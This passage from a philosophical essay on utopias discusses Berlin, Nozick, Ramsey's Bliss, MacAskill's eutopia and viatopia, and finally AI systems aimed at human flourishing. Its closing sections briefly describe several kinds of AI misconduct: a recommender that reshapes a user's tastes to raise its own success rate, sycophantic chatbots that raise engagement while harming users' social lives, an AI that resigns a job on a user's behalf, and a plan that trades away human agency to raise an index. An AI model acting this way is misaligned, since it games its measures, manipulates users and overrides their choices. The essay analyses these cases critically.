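Outland could improve on both values by becoming more like Midland. The other three societies cannot gain in one value without losing in the other, so economists would call them Pareto-optimal. None of them is perfect, and if the two values are incommensurable, there may be no best one among them. They need not be exactly equal in value either. If Northland and Midland were exactly equal, raising Northland's liberty to 8.1 would make it the better society, and it is hard to believe that so small a change would decide which is better.

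Even a society like Midland is not guaranteed to exist. If people could always raise both scores a little, every society could be improved.

Berlin's argument poses a problem for critics who think utopia would leave people with nothing to want. Midland satisfies premise (1), because no change would improve it without some loss. But premise (2) is false there, because some people want more liberty and others want more equality. A critic who says that not all good things can coexist should not also object that people in utopia would be bored because they had them all.

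The argument also allows for a society far better than any that has existed. Berlin thinks the first public duty is to avoid extreme suffering, and he allows no compromise on slavery or on torture for pleasure. Midland is plainly better than a society that scores 2 for both values. Berlin fears the belief in a final solution, because someone who expects to make humanity happy forever may think any number of deaths is justified. People who expect only an improvement have less reason to think that.

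He also makes the practical objection that every solution creates new problems. Children who grow up with the freedom their grandparents longed for soon forget the old troubles and face new ones. If this is true, a utopia would be less stable than its founders hoped, but its people would not run out of problems.

### Three people who want to be first

Some desires conflict however rich a society becomes. Suppose Ida, Jon and Kay run a race and each wants to be the only winner. Unless there is a tie for first, one desire is fulfilled and two are not. If each desire has an intensity of 3, Heathwood's sum for the group is 3 − 3 − 3 = −3 whoever wins. A drug that made all three run twice as fast would not change this sum.

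A desire like this is *positional*, meaning that its fulfilment depends on how a person stands compared with others. There are several ways to reduce the conflict:

- *More contests.* If each of them only wants to be the best at something, Ida can win at running, Jon at singing and Kay at chess, and the sum rises to 9. This fails if all three care only about running.
- *Taking turns.* With suitable handicaps, each could win a third of the races.
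- *Deception.* An organiser could tell each runner privately that the other two had lost. All three would be contented, but at least two would still have an unfulfilled desire.
- *Different desires.* They could come to care more about running well than about winning.

Some of the misery of comparing ourselves with others comes from mistakes. Montesquieu thought it hard to be happier than other people because we think they are happier than they really are, and Farrell adds that people encourage this belief by keeping up appearances. Suppose two neighbours both have lives worth 7 out of 10, and each thinks the other's is worth 8. If they were honest with each other, neither would feel behind.

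Farrell sees a deeper conflict between the utopian wish to make everyone equally happy and the heroic wish for distinction. When King Lear's daughters tell him in Shakespeare's play that he does not need his retinue of knights, he answers that even the poorest beggar has more than he needs. The knights matter to Lear because they mark him as a king. He values them partly because other people have none, whereas utopians value things for their own worth. Farrell cites research suggesting that people in every culture care about status, and argues that they keep accumulating as long as there is someone to outdo.

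This is probably too strong, since most people in Bain and Bongiorno's surveys chose a limited fortune when they could have asked for the largest one. Farrell also treats distinction, dignity and respect as much the same thing, although everyone in a society can have respect and only some can have more of it than others. A utopia could therefore satisfy a man who wants his neighbours to take him seriously, but perhaps not one who wants them to look up to him. Fame is harder to share because it takes up other people's attention. People have at most about sixteen hours of attention to give each day, and they can't give the same attention to both a celebrity and someone else.

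Farrell doubts that anyone can solve the dilemma, and suggests that it may be another name for politics. He also thinks that defenders of freedom and dignity should be the first to notice how a hierarchy harms those at the bottom. In a society with many separate honours, Lear could have his knights as long as they were free to leave him.

### Nozick's stable associations

Robert Nozick, who invented the experience machine, based his own utopia on the freedom to leave. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he asks the reader to imagine a world and the people in it. Those people can also imagine worlds, and each of them can stay or leave for a world they have imagined. Nozick uses the word *association* for a world that its members are free to leave. An association is *stable* if none of its members can imagine another that they would prefer and that they think would last.

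A tyrant could not hold a stable association together. Suppose ten people produce 100 units of goods a year, and nine of them could produce 90 without the tenth, Max. If Max takes 30, the others are left with 70, so they will leave and produce 90 for themselves. He can take at most the 10 that his presence adds. He need not accept less, because if his association offered him 6, a rival that would also gain 10 from him could offer 7, and others could outbid it. Nozick concludes that members of a stable association receive what they contribute, unless they all agree on another rule, such as equal shares.

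He admits that the argument is informal and that there may be no stable associations. For example, suppose a group of *n* people always produces *n*² units and shares them equally. Each member then gets *n* units, so everyone does better in a larger group and keeps leaving to join one.

Nozick expects a stable association to contain people with different talents who delight in one another, rather than rivals competing to be the best at the same thing. That would suit Ida, Jon and Kay if they had different ambitions. If all three cared only about running, each would look for company among slower runners, who would have to be willing to lose.

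### Why there would be many communities

In the real world, people cannot create their neighbours by imagining them, so Nozick proposes a *framework*, a society in which people may found communities, join any that will admit them, and leave. He gives three reasons to expect a variety of communities. People differ so much that it is hard to think of one society that would suit Buddha, Frank Sinatra and Emma Goldman. They also weigh conflicting goods differently, so someone who prefers Northland's mixture of liberty and equality should not have to live in Southland. And even if one kind of society were best for everyone, nobody could work out in advance what it was like.

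The third reason leads Nozick to distinguish designing a society from filtering. A designer thinks up one society and builds it. In a filter, people try out many communities and leave or change the ones they dislike, so the better ones grow and other communities copy them. When circumstances change, people can also retry an idea that failed before.

The communities themselves need not be liberal. A kibbutz may require its members to share everything equally, and a religious village may ban books, since anyone who objects can go elsewhere. The framework excludes only what Nozick calls imperialistic utopianism, which would force everyone into one pattern. Missionaries may still try to persuade the whole world to join them.

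*Fictional Utopias, Dystopias, and the Problem of Evil* argues that Nozick's framework permits people to attempt a utopia but does not make it possible for them to succeed. Similarly, no law forbids us to live in the century of Socrates, but we cannot do it. Part of this objection relies on defining a utopia as a complete and unchanging order, whereas Nozick wanted a continuing process with no fixed end state. But permission is indeed not enough, since people who want to start a farming commune, for example, also need land.

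### What the right to leave can't do

If a community is hard to leave, the fact that people stay is poor evidence that it is good. Suppose a woman rates life in her village at 5 and life in another town at 8, but the burden of moving would take 4 points off. She will stay, because moving would leave her at 4. Bader argues in *The framework for utopia* that stability of this kind is not enough, and neither is stability that results from force. A community is utopian only if its members would stay even if nobody stopped them from leaving and moving was no burden.

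Nozick recognises the problem, especially for someone who has made friends in a community that later changes its rules. He suggests that people who join a community ask for a contract promising compensation for such changes, which they could use to pay for a move. The money would not make up for losing family members who stayed behind.

Children never agree to the terms of the community they grow up in. Nozick says that somebody must make sure they know about other ways of life, but that their parents may want to keep them from learning about a sexually free community a hundred miles away. He leaves this conflict unresolved, but his own model suggests an answer. In the imaginary version, a person who creates a world may not design or condition its other inhabitants so that they are bound to want to live there. By the same standard, if a village raises its children to be unable to want any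 other life, their wish to stay doesn't show that it is a good place to live. If Nozick applied this rule to real communities, his framework would need schools or visits that parents could not refuse.

The right to leave can also increase inequality. Suppose a surgeon who produces 200 units a year shares equally with four neighbours who produce 50 each. Everyone gets 400 ÷ 5 = 80. If the surgeon moves to a community without sharing, she has 200 and her old neighbours have 50 each. Nozick would let a community require its members to share but not stop them from leaving, and he forbids the wider state to tax one community for the benefit of another. Equal sharing would therefore last only among people who believed in it. Someone who needed constant care and produced nothing would depend on other people's generosity or their belief in sharing. If machines did nearly all the work, most people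 would be in a similar position, and the machines' owners could move to communities that didn't require them to share.

Being free to leave a community does not protect its members against harm from outside. If a village upstream poisons the river, the people downstream can move away, but they should not have to. Nozick therefore wants a central authority to stop communities from invading or robbing one another and to settle their disputes. This authority would have to decide what counts as harm. Poisoned water surely counts, but Nozick thinks that being upset merely by knowing that people elsewhere live differently does not. He says little about how to control an authority strong enough to do this.

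Nozick concedes that a free system would let someone sell himself into slavery. Yet the central authority is supposed to protect people's right to leave, which a slave has given up. If everyone did the same, he says, the framework would stop working until the next generation came of age. A defender of the framework would do better to refuse to enforce such contracts, because the framework can filter out a community only if its members can leave.

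### Four doors and a changing utopia

Karnofsky describes a future in which people can leave their society with almost no difficulty. Each citizen starts in a waiting room with four doors. Door 1 leads to today's world without obvious evils such as disease, hunger and violence. Door 2 leads to a world where everyone feels constant pleasure, or perhaps constant serenity. Door 3 leads to a world where people have everything they need and spend their time on art, games and science, but still compete, envy one another and fail. Door 4 leads to a similar world whose people are calmer and less jealous.

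Citizens also choose how they can reconsider. They can remember that silently reciting a code lets them leave at any time, or they can forget that there is a way out and return to the waiting room after ten years. People who remember the exit cannot reliably convince those who chose to forget it. Anyone may design another world and add a door to it. Karnofsky finds this arrangement fairly satisfying, although he doesn't find any of the four worlds satisfying by itself.

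The ten-year rule handles commitment better than Nozick's slavery contract, because someone who thinks an escape route would spoil her life can forget about it, though not forever. The waiting room deals less well with children, because if every citizen starts there as an adult, somebody must already have raised her and given her some idea of what to want.

A more serious difficulty is that a person's choice of door may change how she judges the others. Suppose that at every ten-year review, a tenth of the people outside Door 2 decide to try it, and that nobody who has tried it ever leaves. Karnofsky's citizens live long enough for two tries of 60 to 70 years behind each of the four doors, or roughly 500 years. Over that time there would be fifty reviews, after which only about 0.5% of people would still be outside Door 2 (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). We could not tell from the number of people behind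 each door whether they had all discovered that pleasure is best or whether pleasure had made them unable to care about anything else.

Wells's changing utopia offers variety over time instead. The "kinetic" society of his *A Modern Utopia* (1905) is a single world state, so people who dislike how it is run can't move elsewhere and have to persuade others to change it. This gives them a reason to take part in politics. A world state also suits problems that no community can solve alone, such as a polluted ocean. But someone who loses the argument may have to wait a long time, whereas in Nozick's framework a minority can try its idea in one village without first convincing the world. Farrell notes that conservatives fear the levelling effect even of a utopia that changes.

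Karnofsky thinks real societies should also improve by small steps. If calm became easy to achieve, many people might choose it, while others might try it, decide that it made life less interesting, and stop. A society could combine gradual improvement with Wells's idea by letting communities experiment separately and changing the common rules when an experiment turned out well.

### Whether a framework takes sides

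Bader says that Nozick can identify a utopia without any theory of the good, because he asks only whether its members think it best by their own standards. They are judging its institutions, so their lives may still be miserable in other respects. The framework sets conditions for seeking a good life but doesn't describe one, so a woman in Karnofsky's waiting room would still have to decide whether hedonists are right about Door 2.

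But even the conditions depend on some views about value. A society has to decide which preferences produced by conditioning should count, how much children must learn, and what counts as harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick held in later work that a society may compel people only to respect one another's negative rights, such as the right not to be attacked. Someone who thinks everyone also has a right to food and schooling will want a different framework.

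The framework also suits people who prize choice. Nozick mentions those who want all of humanity to unite in one task. They may recruit volunteers, but they cannot have what they want unless everybody agrees. A woman who values her village because nobody there ever thought of leaving would lose something once leaving became an ordinary option, even if she stayed. By Berlin's reasoning these are real losses, and a framework for all utopias is only one possible mixture of liberty, unity and tradition.

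That doesn't make it a bad mixture. Suppose ninety people in a village of a hundred would prefer that nobody could leave, and the other ten want to go. The ninety lose some of their sense of unity if the ten are allowed to leave, but they can still live together as they like, whereas the ten lose control of nearly their whole lives if they have to stay. Most people who didn't know which group they would be in would presumably want villagers to be free to leave.

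## What long-term planning could aim at

Villagers who are free to leave still have to decide some things with everyone else, such as how much wealth to leave to people not yet born. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save if all generations count equally. He measured every plan against *Bliss*, the highest rate of enjoyment the community can obtain after subtracting the burden of its work.

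Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to count enjoyment for less merely because it comes later, and he refused to do so. Without this discounting, plans are hard to compare, because two plans that go on forever may both add up to infinite enjoyment. HET Website's *The Ramsey Exercise* presents Bliss as his way around the problem. He adds up how far enjoyment falls short of Bliss over time, which can give a finite total. The best plan is the one with the smallest total.

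### Saving for Bliss

Ramsey's rule for finding the best plan is:

saving × marginal utility of consumption = Bliss − present rate of enjoyment

Marginal utility is the enjoyment people gain from spending one more pound. Ramsey credits the economist John Maynard Keynes with a simple explanation of the rule. If a family that saves £300 a year spends an extra pound, it saves only £299 and reaches every later stage about 1/300 of a year late. It stays at its present level that much longer and has that much less time in Bliss. If the family is saving the right amount, the enjoyment from the extra pound exactly makes up for the delay.

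In Ramsey's example, the family earns £500 and Bliss is 8 units of enjoyment. If the family spends £200, it enjoys 3 units, and spending another pound would add about 1/60 of a unit. Under the rule, it should save (8 − 3) ÷ (1/60) = £300. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

If we ignore the burden of work and assume that enjoyment is B − 1/c, where B is Bliss and c is consumption, the shortfall from Bliss is 1/c and marginal utility is 1/c². Under the rule, s × 1/c² = 1/c, where s is saving, so s = c. People therefore save half their income, however rich they are. If their capital earns 4 per cent a year, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and doubles about every 35 years. Each doubling halves the shortfall, so they approach Bliss for ever and never reach it.

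An aim can therefore be coherent even if nobody will ever achieve it. These people can use Bliss to work out how much to save this year, although no generation will live in it. Ramsey also allowed for communities that do reach Bliss, whose members would have no use for more income or leisure. They would stop saving but go on consuming, and they could still do any work they didn't mind. They would also still form new wants, as Epicurus's wise man does.

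Ramsey assumed that enjoyment has a ceiling, which he called Bliss. If enjoyment rose by the same amount every time consumption doubled, there would be no Bliss from which to measure a shortfall. He dismissed that possibility because he thought economic causes alone could give people only a finite rate of enjoyment. This is plausible if people's capacity for enjoyment never changes, as he assumed, but people who could redesign their minds might keep raising the ceiling. Ramsey noted that future inventions might put Bliss higher than it then appeared, and he counted this as a reason to save more.

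The model also doesn't specify what people should save for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* suggests reading "enjoyment" broadly, as well-being. A hedonist and a perfectionist could then accept the same equation and both save half their income, but use the capital to build very different societies.

### Why a near-best future may be a narrow target

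In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks that humanity could lose nearly everything it might have had by choosing the wrong society. In *No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought essay from that collection, he and Fin Moorhouse use "eutopia" to mean a future with at least 90 per cent of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. They define these percentages by comparing futures with gambles. For example, a future has 50 per cent of the value if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

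Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all very happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended, nature has recovered, and people can choose among many cultures. They think it is probably a mistake to prefer this utopia to a coin toss that might kill everyone, though most of us surely would.

Their first argument is that one mistake could ruin an otherwise excellent future. If hedonism is true, a society devoted to friendship and achievement may waste resources that could have supported far more pleasure. If an objective list theory is true, a galaxy of blissful machines without knowledge or autonomy lacks almost everything of value. A society might also treat conscious software as property, or have far too few or too many people. Many of these questions have no answer that is safe on every reasonable moral view.

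They model this by treating value as a product of factors. Suppose a future scores 0.8 out of 1 on each of happiness, freedom, variety, fairness and knowledge. The product is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so it has about a third of the possible value. To reach 90 per cent, it would need about 0.98 on all five. If the scores are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected product is (½)⁵, or about 0.03.

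The second argument concerns how value grows with resources. On an *unbounded* view, value has no ceiling. If twice the resources can always produce twice the value, a near-best future has to use nearly all of them. The essay estimates that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. The two philosophers also expect the best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all the others, so a near-best future would need to use its resources in almost exactly the best way.

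On a *bounded* view, value has a ceiling. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, humanity can probably change the total only slightly, even though a good society might seem able to get close to the ceiling easily. Over such a small range, even a curve that levels off is nearly straight, so the view behaves like an unbounded one.

Suppose instead that the ceiling applies to humanity's own contribution. Let *x* star systems full of good lives be worth x/(1 + x), which approaches 1 as *x* grows, and let systems full of bad lives subtract value by the same formula. A civilisation with 10²² good systems and one bad one then gets almost 1 for the good systems and loses ½ for the bad one, so a single bad system removes about half its value. If we subtract the number of bad systems from the number of good ones before applying the formula, the bad system makes no noticeable difference.

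Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this last method makes a near-best future easy to reach. They reject the method partly because, in a universe where good and bad exactly cancel out, adding one happy star system could raise the total from 0 to ½. That is strange, but it is also strange to think that one bad star system could cancel half the value of 10²² good ones.

A target can be narrow and still likely to be reached. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, they point out, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers looked for the ways that work.

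### Objections to the narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only moral views that can rank any two futures, and they acknowledge that this is a large assumption. Berlin would reject it. If liberty and equality have no common measure, nobody can say whether Midland has 90 per cent of the value of the best possible society, and the question of how hard it is to reach eutopia has no definite answer.

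Multiplying the scores is also only one way to combine goods. It suits cases where lacking one good spoils the rest, as constant pain can spoil freedom. In other cases one good can make up for another, so a society with less achievement and closer friendships may be just as good. The scores may not be independent either, because people who reason well about one moral question will probably do better on the others.

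Even if multiplying the factors together is the right model, how much a planner can achieve depends on how many factors there are. With five factors at 0.8, raising one of them to 1 increases the total from 0.33 to 0.41. With a hundred factors at 0.8, the total starts at about 0.0000000002, and raising one to 1 still leaves it close to zero.

A society's percentage of the best feasible future is also a poor guide to what living there would be like. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, this discovery cut the score of a one-planet utopia by a factor of a billion, but it would not have made anyone's life there worse. "No easy eutopia" concerns how much better things might have been, so it does little to support critics who say that people in a utopia would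 have nothing to live for.

Planning is harder still for someone who is unsure which moral view is right. In an example from the essay, a planner gives equal credence to three views. Common-sense utopia has 0.0001 of the value of the best future on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the other two, for an average of about 0.53. She should therefore narrowly prefer it to a coin toss between extinction and the best future. But this assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views. If the difference is a thousand times greater on the unbounded view, the weighted average falls to (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 1,002 ≈ 0.0017. Even a 1 per cent chance of the best future would then be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The two philosophers have no agreed way to choose the scale, which is a good reason not to risk a civilisation on the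 result.

MacAskill still argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives could add more value than making survival more likely. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and a surviving future would be worth 10 per cent of the best one, then guaranteeing survival adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. He concedes that this may be much harder than guaranteeing survival. A commenter on the Forethought newsletter adds that if the danger is greatest in the next few years, it makes sense to deal with that first.

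### A ceiling that rewards variety

MacAskill has since proposed his own bounded view, developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. Forethought's *The Saturation View* responds to the worry that nearly every existing theory implies we should find the single most efficient happy life and copy it as often as possible. MacAskill suggests that near-duplicates add less and less value, and that their total value has a limit. If the first life of a certain kind is worth 1 and each copy is worth half as much as the one before, ten identical lives are worth just under 2, while ten very different lives are worth 10. A planner who accepts this view will at some point stop adding similar lives and look for new ways to live well.

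This is saturation of value, not of desire. On this view, the millionth woman to live a familiar kind of life may enjoy it as much as the first did, even though her life adds almost no value to the world. A commenter on the Forethought summary objects that giving one person a sweet nobody had ever tasted could then do more good than giving a vast population perfect bliss of a familiar kind. The commenter also offers a better explanation of why variety appeals to us, which is that people have better lives when they can meet others unlike themselves.

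Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that if there is also a limit to how bad suffering can be, a trillion tortured lives may be hardly worse than a billion, but if there is no limit, tiny chances of enormous suffering will dominate every decision. MacAskill grants that his view's implications for very bad worlds are "hard to stomach".

The Cosmos Institute's main objection is that nobody can rank futures in advance. Its essay cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that people cannot know today what they will discover only tomorrow, and Mill, who thought people learn which lives are worth living through "experiments in living". On this view, variety is valuable because it leads to such discoveries. The objection is valid against anyone who claims to have calculated the best future. But planners still have to compare futures, and the institute agrees that some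 are much better than others.

### A destination, the next problem or a waystation

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), another essay by MacAskill, compares three aims for planners who don't know what the best future is like. The first is a final state, an ideal society that people work out and then build. MacAskill objects that many earlier utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, now look dystopian, and he expects our descendants to think the same of our utopias. Bliss partly avoids this objection because Ramsey said almost nothing about how people would live in it, but that also gives planners very little to build.

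The second aim is to solve the most urgent problem and then move on to the next. Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly later called it protopia. It is attractive because people can usually agree that cholera is bad without agreeing on what makes a life good, and because they can find out fairly soon whether a new sewer works.

MacAskill thinks tackling the most urgent problem first is not enough when many huge problems arrive together, as he expects them to if AI far surpasses human ability. Suppose one policy would end most disease in ten years but leave a single government in control of the technology, while another would take thirty years and keep power dispersed. A planner who looks only at the most urgent problem will choose the first. Someone thinking about later centuries may choose the second, even though people would die in the extra twenty years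 of diseases the first policy would have ended. A follower of Popper could rightly answer that tyranny is an urgent problem too, but to weigh it against disease she needs some view of where society should be going.

Piecemeal engineering aims only at removing evils, so it also offers no guidance for a society that has run out of urgent problems. A planner who follows it cannot help the retired doctor decide how to spend her afternoons.

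The third aim is a waystation. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord earlier proposed a *long reflection*, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what the best society would be. Someone would have to keep the peace throughout and decide when the debate was over. If the period lasted a thousand years, about forty generations would live and die before it ended.

The long reflection is one version of a more general idea, *viatopia*. MacAskill defines viatopia as an intermediate stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future is like. A teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still see that an education will help, and MacAskill thinks a society can prepare itself in the same way.

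The comparison offers limited reassurance. We know that education helps teenagers because we have seen millions of them grow up, but nobody has seen a civilisation reach a near-best future. Planners can tell whether a society is rich and peaceful, but to judge whether it is on track for such a future, they need at least a rough idea of what that future would be like.

### Are its goods neutral?

MacAskill fills in the idea with what he calls societal primary goods. The political philosopher John Rawls used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. The Forethought essay suggests five equivalents for a whole society:

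- material abundance;
- scientific knowledge and technological ability;
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition;
- the ability to gain from trade;
- a very low risk of catastrophe.

Low risk is the aim closest to neutral, since nearly every ideal requires someone to be alive to pursue it. Abundance is less neutral. An Epicurean community wants few goods, and MacAskill notes that on some religious and conservative views, technological progress may keep destroying virtuous ways of life. A rich society could let such people live simply, but their children would grow up knowing they could have more.

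The essay also lists conditions that help a society choose its direction. The society should keep many futures open, encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, and help people get what they value. These conditions suit philosophers better than a believer who thinks God has already revealed the right way to live, since she would see centuries of open debate as prolonged error.

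The last condition, that nobody should be able to overturn these arrangements easily, conflicts with keeping futures open. If a large majority wanted to end the debate and settle on one way of life for good, a stable viatopia would have to obstruct them. This may be justified for the same reason that it seems sensible to refuse to enforce slavery contracts. But then viatopia isn't neutral, because it favours being able to change course later.

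### Who steers?

MacAskill writes of a society that steers itself, but somebody has to hold the wheel. Even well-informed and fair-minded people might be unable to agree on a direction. Suppose three equal groups rank three futures as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poets | Arcadia | Babel | Cosmos |
| Builders | Babel | Cosmos | Arcadia |
| Explorers | Cosmos | Arcadia | Babel |

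Two of three groups prefer Arcadia to Babel, two prefer Babel to Cosmos, and two prefer Cosmos to Arcadia. Whichever future they choose, a majority would prefer another. The outcome may depend on the order of the votes, and the person, committee or AI system that sets the order would then have much of the control over which future is chosen.

One way out is to make fewer decisions in common. In an online reply to the essay, Charbel Raphael suggests combining all three aims through local "mini-topias" much like Nozick's communities, a separate budget for urgent problems, and viatopia as a shared culture. He considers the shared culture the hard part because common values usually come from history rather than design, although he thinks the United Nations Charter shows that people can deliberately create some agreement.

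A defender of markets would go further and say that nobody should steer society's future. People could buy the kind of life they wanted, while governments broke up monopolies and taxed pollution and other harms to third parties. The best future would then emerge without anyone having to describe it. This view has some merit, since prices combine a great deal of knowledge that no planner has.

Economists have proved only that ideal markets lead to a Pareto-optimal result, in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A society where one person owned every machine and everyone else had nothing to sell could also be Pareto-optimal. To get a fair result from markets, a society may first have to redistribute a great deal of wealth, and it has to decide how much. People who are not yet born can't bid in markets at all.

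Ramsey considers a society in which families decide for themselves how much to save and every family line goes on for ever. If some families care less than others about later enjoyment, he concludes, the society eventually divides into two classes, with the thrifty living in Bliss and everyone else having barely enough to survive.

### An answer to the objection, or a postponement?

People in a viatopia would still have plenty to want and do, because they would still be working out where to go. That work would involve inquiry and living together, and they would need to keep their ability to make choices. So far, viatopia avoids the objection to utopia.

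But finding the best future is a telic project in Setiya's sense, since success would end it. If the people of a viatopia finished the task, they would face the question Mill asked about his reforms, whether achieving their goal would make them happy. MacAskill deliberately leaves open what happens next. If people came to accept hedonism, a well-run viatopia might lead to a universe of blissful machines with no choices to make. Critics who dread that outcome could argue against it, but they would have no guarantee of preventing it.

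Postponing the question is reasonable if later generations will know more than we do. It is less satisfactory if the destination is like Bliss in the formula B − 1/c, which people approach forever but never reach. Every generation would then live at the waystation, which would have to be a good home as well as a good starting point. The Forethought list, which MacAskill calls provisional, includes wealth, science, peace and debate, but not friendship, play or music.

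## Flourishing as a goal for AI systems and AI-assisted planning

If human planners forget about friendship, people will still make friends. The same omission could do more damage if AI systems did much of the planning and pursued their written goals very effectively. Designers could tell such a system to infer what people would want on reflection, to raise a measured index of flourishing, or to protect the conditions in which people pursue their own ends.

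### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky proposed the first approach, *coherent extrapolated volition*, in 2004. He thought a superintelligent AI should not simply act on humanity's present wishes, because people are often confused, biased and ignorant. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) summarises his alternative, in which the AI works out what people would want if they were wiser, knew more and had longer to deliberate, and then acts where those wishes agree.

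The proposal is attractive because designers would not have to decide which theory of well-being is true. But it is an idealised desire theory for the whole species, so the AI would still have to decide which desires to discard as products of conditioning.

Better information may not produce agreement either. If the Poets, Builders and Explorers still rank their three futures differently after perfect reflection, an AI that acts only on shared wishes would leave the choice to them. That may be right, but the method would then provide no goal for their most important decision. Laukkonen and colleagues do not assume that ideas of flourishing lead to a single coherent end point.

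An AI can bypass a person's agency even when it correctly extrapolates what she would want. Suppose it predicts that Nora, after a year's thought, would leave her job to train as a nurse. If it resigns on her behalf today, she gets what she would have wanted, but she has not chosen it. It could instead tell her the prediction and let her decide, acting as an adviser rather than a planner.

### Preferences that people express now

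Developers already train AI systems on people's actual preferences. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers train the system to produce answers the model scores highly. Systems trained this way follow instructions more reliably. But Laukkonen and colleagues point out that users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. Preferences also change with circumstances, and a record of them does not show which ones anyone ought to satisfy.

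The objection is more serious when the system can change what people want. Suppose a recommendation program pleases Leo 60 per cent of the time when he wants history and 95 per cent of the time when he wants quizzes. If it gradually turns him from history to quizzes, its success rate rises from 60 to 95 per cent, even though it is no better at finding either. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that purchases and time spent are therefore weak evidence of welfare whenever a system helps shape the preferences behind them.

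Some evidence suggests that greater engagement does not always mean greater well-being. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) cites an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic chatbots were less satisfied with meeting people in person but more likely to come back to the chatbot. A company that judged its product by return visits would have counted the more sycophantic chatbots as a success.

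Other people also shape our preferences, and a girl's love of chess is not worthless just because her aunt taught her to play. Ruan gives more weight to a preference if the person is well informed, endorses it on reflection and can still revise it. The girl's love of chess probably meets these conditions, but Leo may not even know that his tastes have changed. Thorough conditioning could also lead him to endorse his new tastes, so it matters too whether he can easily get history programmes when he wants them.

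### Measuring how people's lives go

If preferences are unreliable, a planner might measure people's lives directly. The Global Flourishing Study is one of the largest attempts to do this. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report its first wave, which included 202,898 participants in 22 countries, in *The Global Flourishing Study*. They intend to survey the same people every year for five years. Gallup collected most of the first wave in 2023, according to another analysis of the data, *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*.

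The main index has twelve questions, two on each of six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Participants answer on a scale from 0 to 10. For example, they rate how worthwhile they feel the things they do are and how often they worry about monthly expenses. Indonesia had the highest average, 8.10, and Japan the lowest, 5.89. The United States scored 7.11 and the United Kingdom 6.79.

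The choice of domains affects the ranking. Mexico comes second with 8.19 if the two questions about money are left out, but including them moves it down to fourth and Israel up to second. Japan's low score could reflect how people there use a rating scale as well as how they live, and Hornsey and colleagues found that people in holistic cultures have lower ideals.

The index's six domains do not include agency. The full survey is much longer (*Survey sampling design in wave 1 of the Global Flourishing Study* counts 109 distinct items), so researchers can study many things outside the index. But a planner who tried only to raise the index would have no direct reason to let people make decisions. A healthy, cheerful man with good friends and a strong sense of purpose could score very well while a machine ran his town and most of his life.

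VanderWeele and colleagues did not design the index as a target for such a planner. They say that no assessment can measure all of flourishing. They also say that nobody flourishes perfectly in this life, which makes their ideal much like Ramsey's Bliss.

### Scoring the advice that AI gives

Researchers have also begun to grade AI systems on whether their answers support flourishing. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) put 1,229 questions to 28 language models. Some questions had correct answers, while others described realistic situations and asked for advice. Other language models, acting as experts, graded the advice. The best model scored 72 out of 100, and the weakest areas included character, meaning, and faith.

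Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a seventh domain to the six in the Global Flourishing Study. VanderWeele regards a religious community as a *pathway* to flourishing, like work or education, rather than a component of it. The technology company Gloo, which directed the research, and the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, helped develop the longer list. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) describes a version of the test that grades answers from an explicitly Christian perspective. A Christian user may reasonably want that, but an atheist would want a different test, so a single score can't serve both.

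These benchmarks also grade answers to single questions and don't measure how using a chatbot affects people over time. A chatbot could score well by giving excellent advice about friendship, even if its user talks to it every evening instead of seeing his friends.

### One change and three verdicts

Suppose planners in a rich society replace the money domain with agency, so that their index again has six domains, each scored from 0 to 10. An AI proposes a plan that would raise the other five from 7 to 9 and reduce agency from 8 to 2. Whether the index favours the plan depends on how they combine the scores:

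| Rule | Before | After | Allows the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 43 ÷ 6 ≈ 7.17 | 47 ÷ 6 ≈ 7.83 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | (7⁵ × 8)^(1/6) ≈ 7.16 | (9⁵ × 2)^(1/6) ≈ 7.00 | No |
| Minimum of 5 for agency | 8 | 2 | No |

The arithmetic mean is the right rule if a point in any domain is worth as much as a point in any other, however low a domain's score is. The five gains add ten points and the loss of agency subtracts six. By this rule, the plan would be an improvement even if agency fell to 0, because the mean would still be 7.5. Mond could use the same calculation to defend much of what he does in *Brave New World*.

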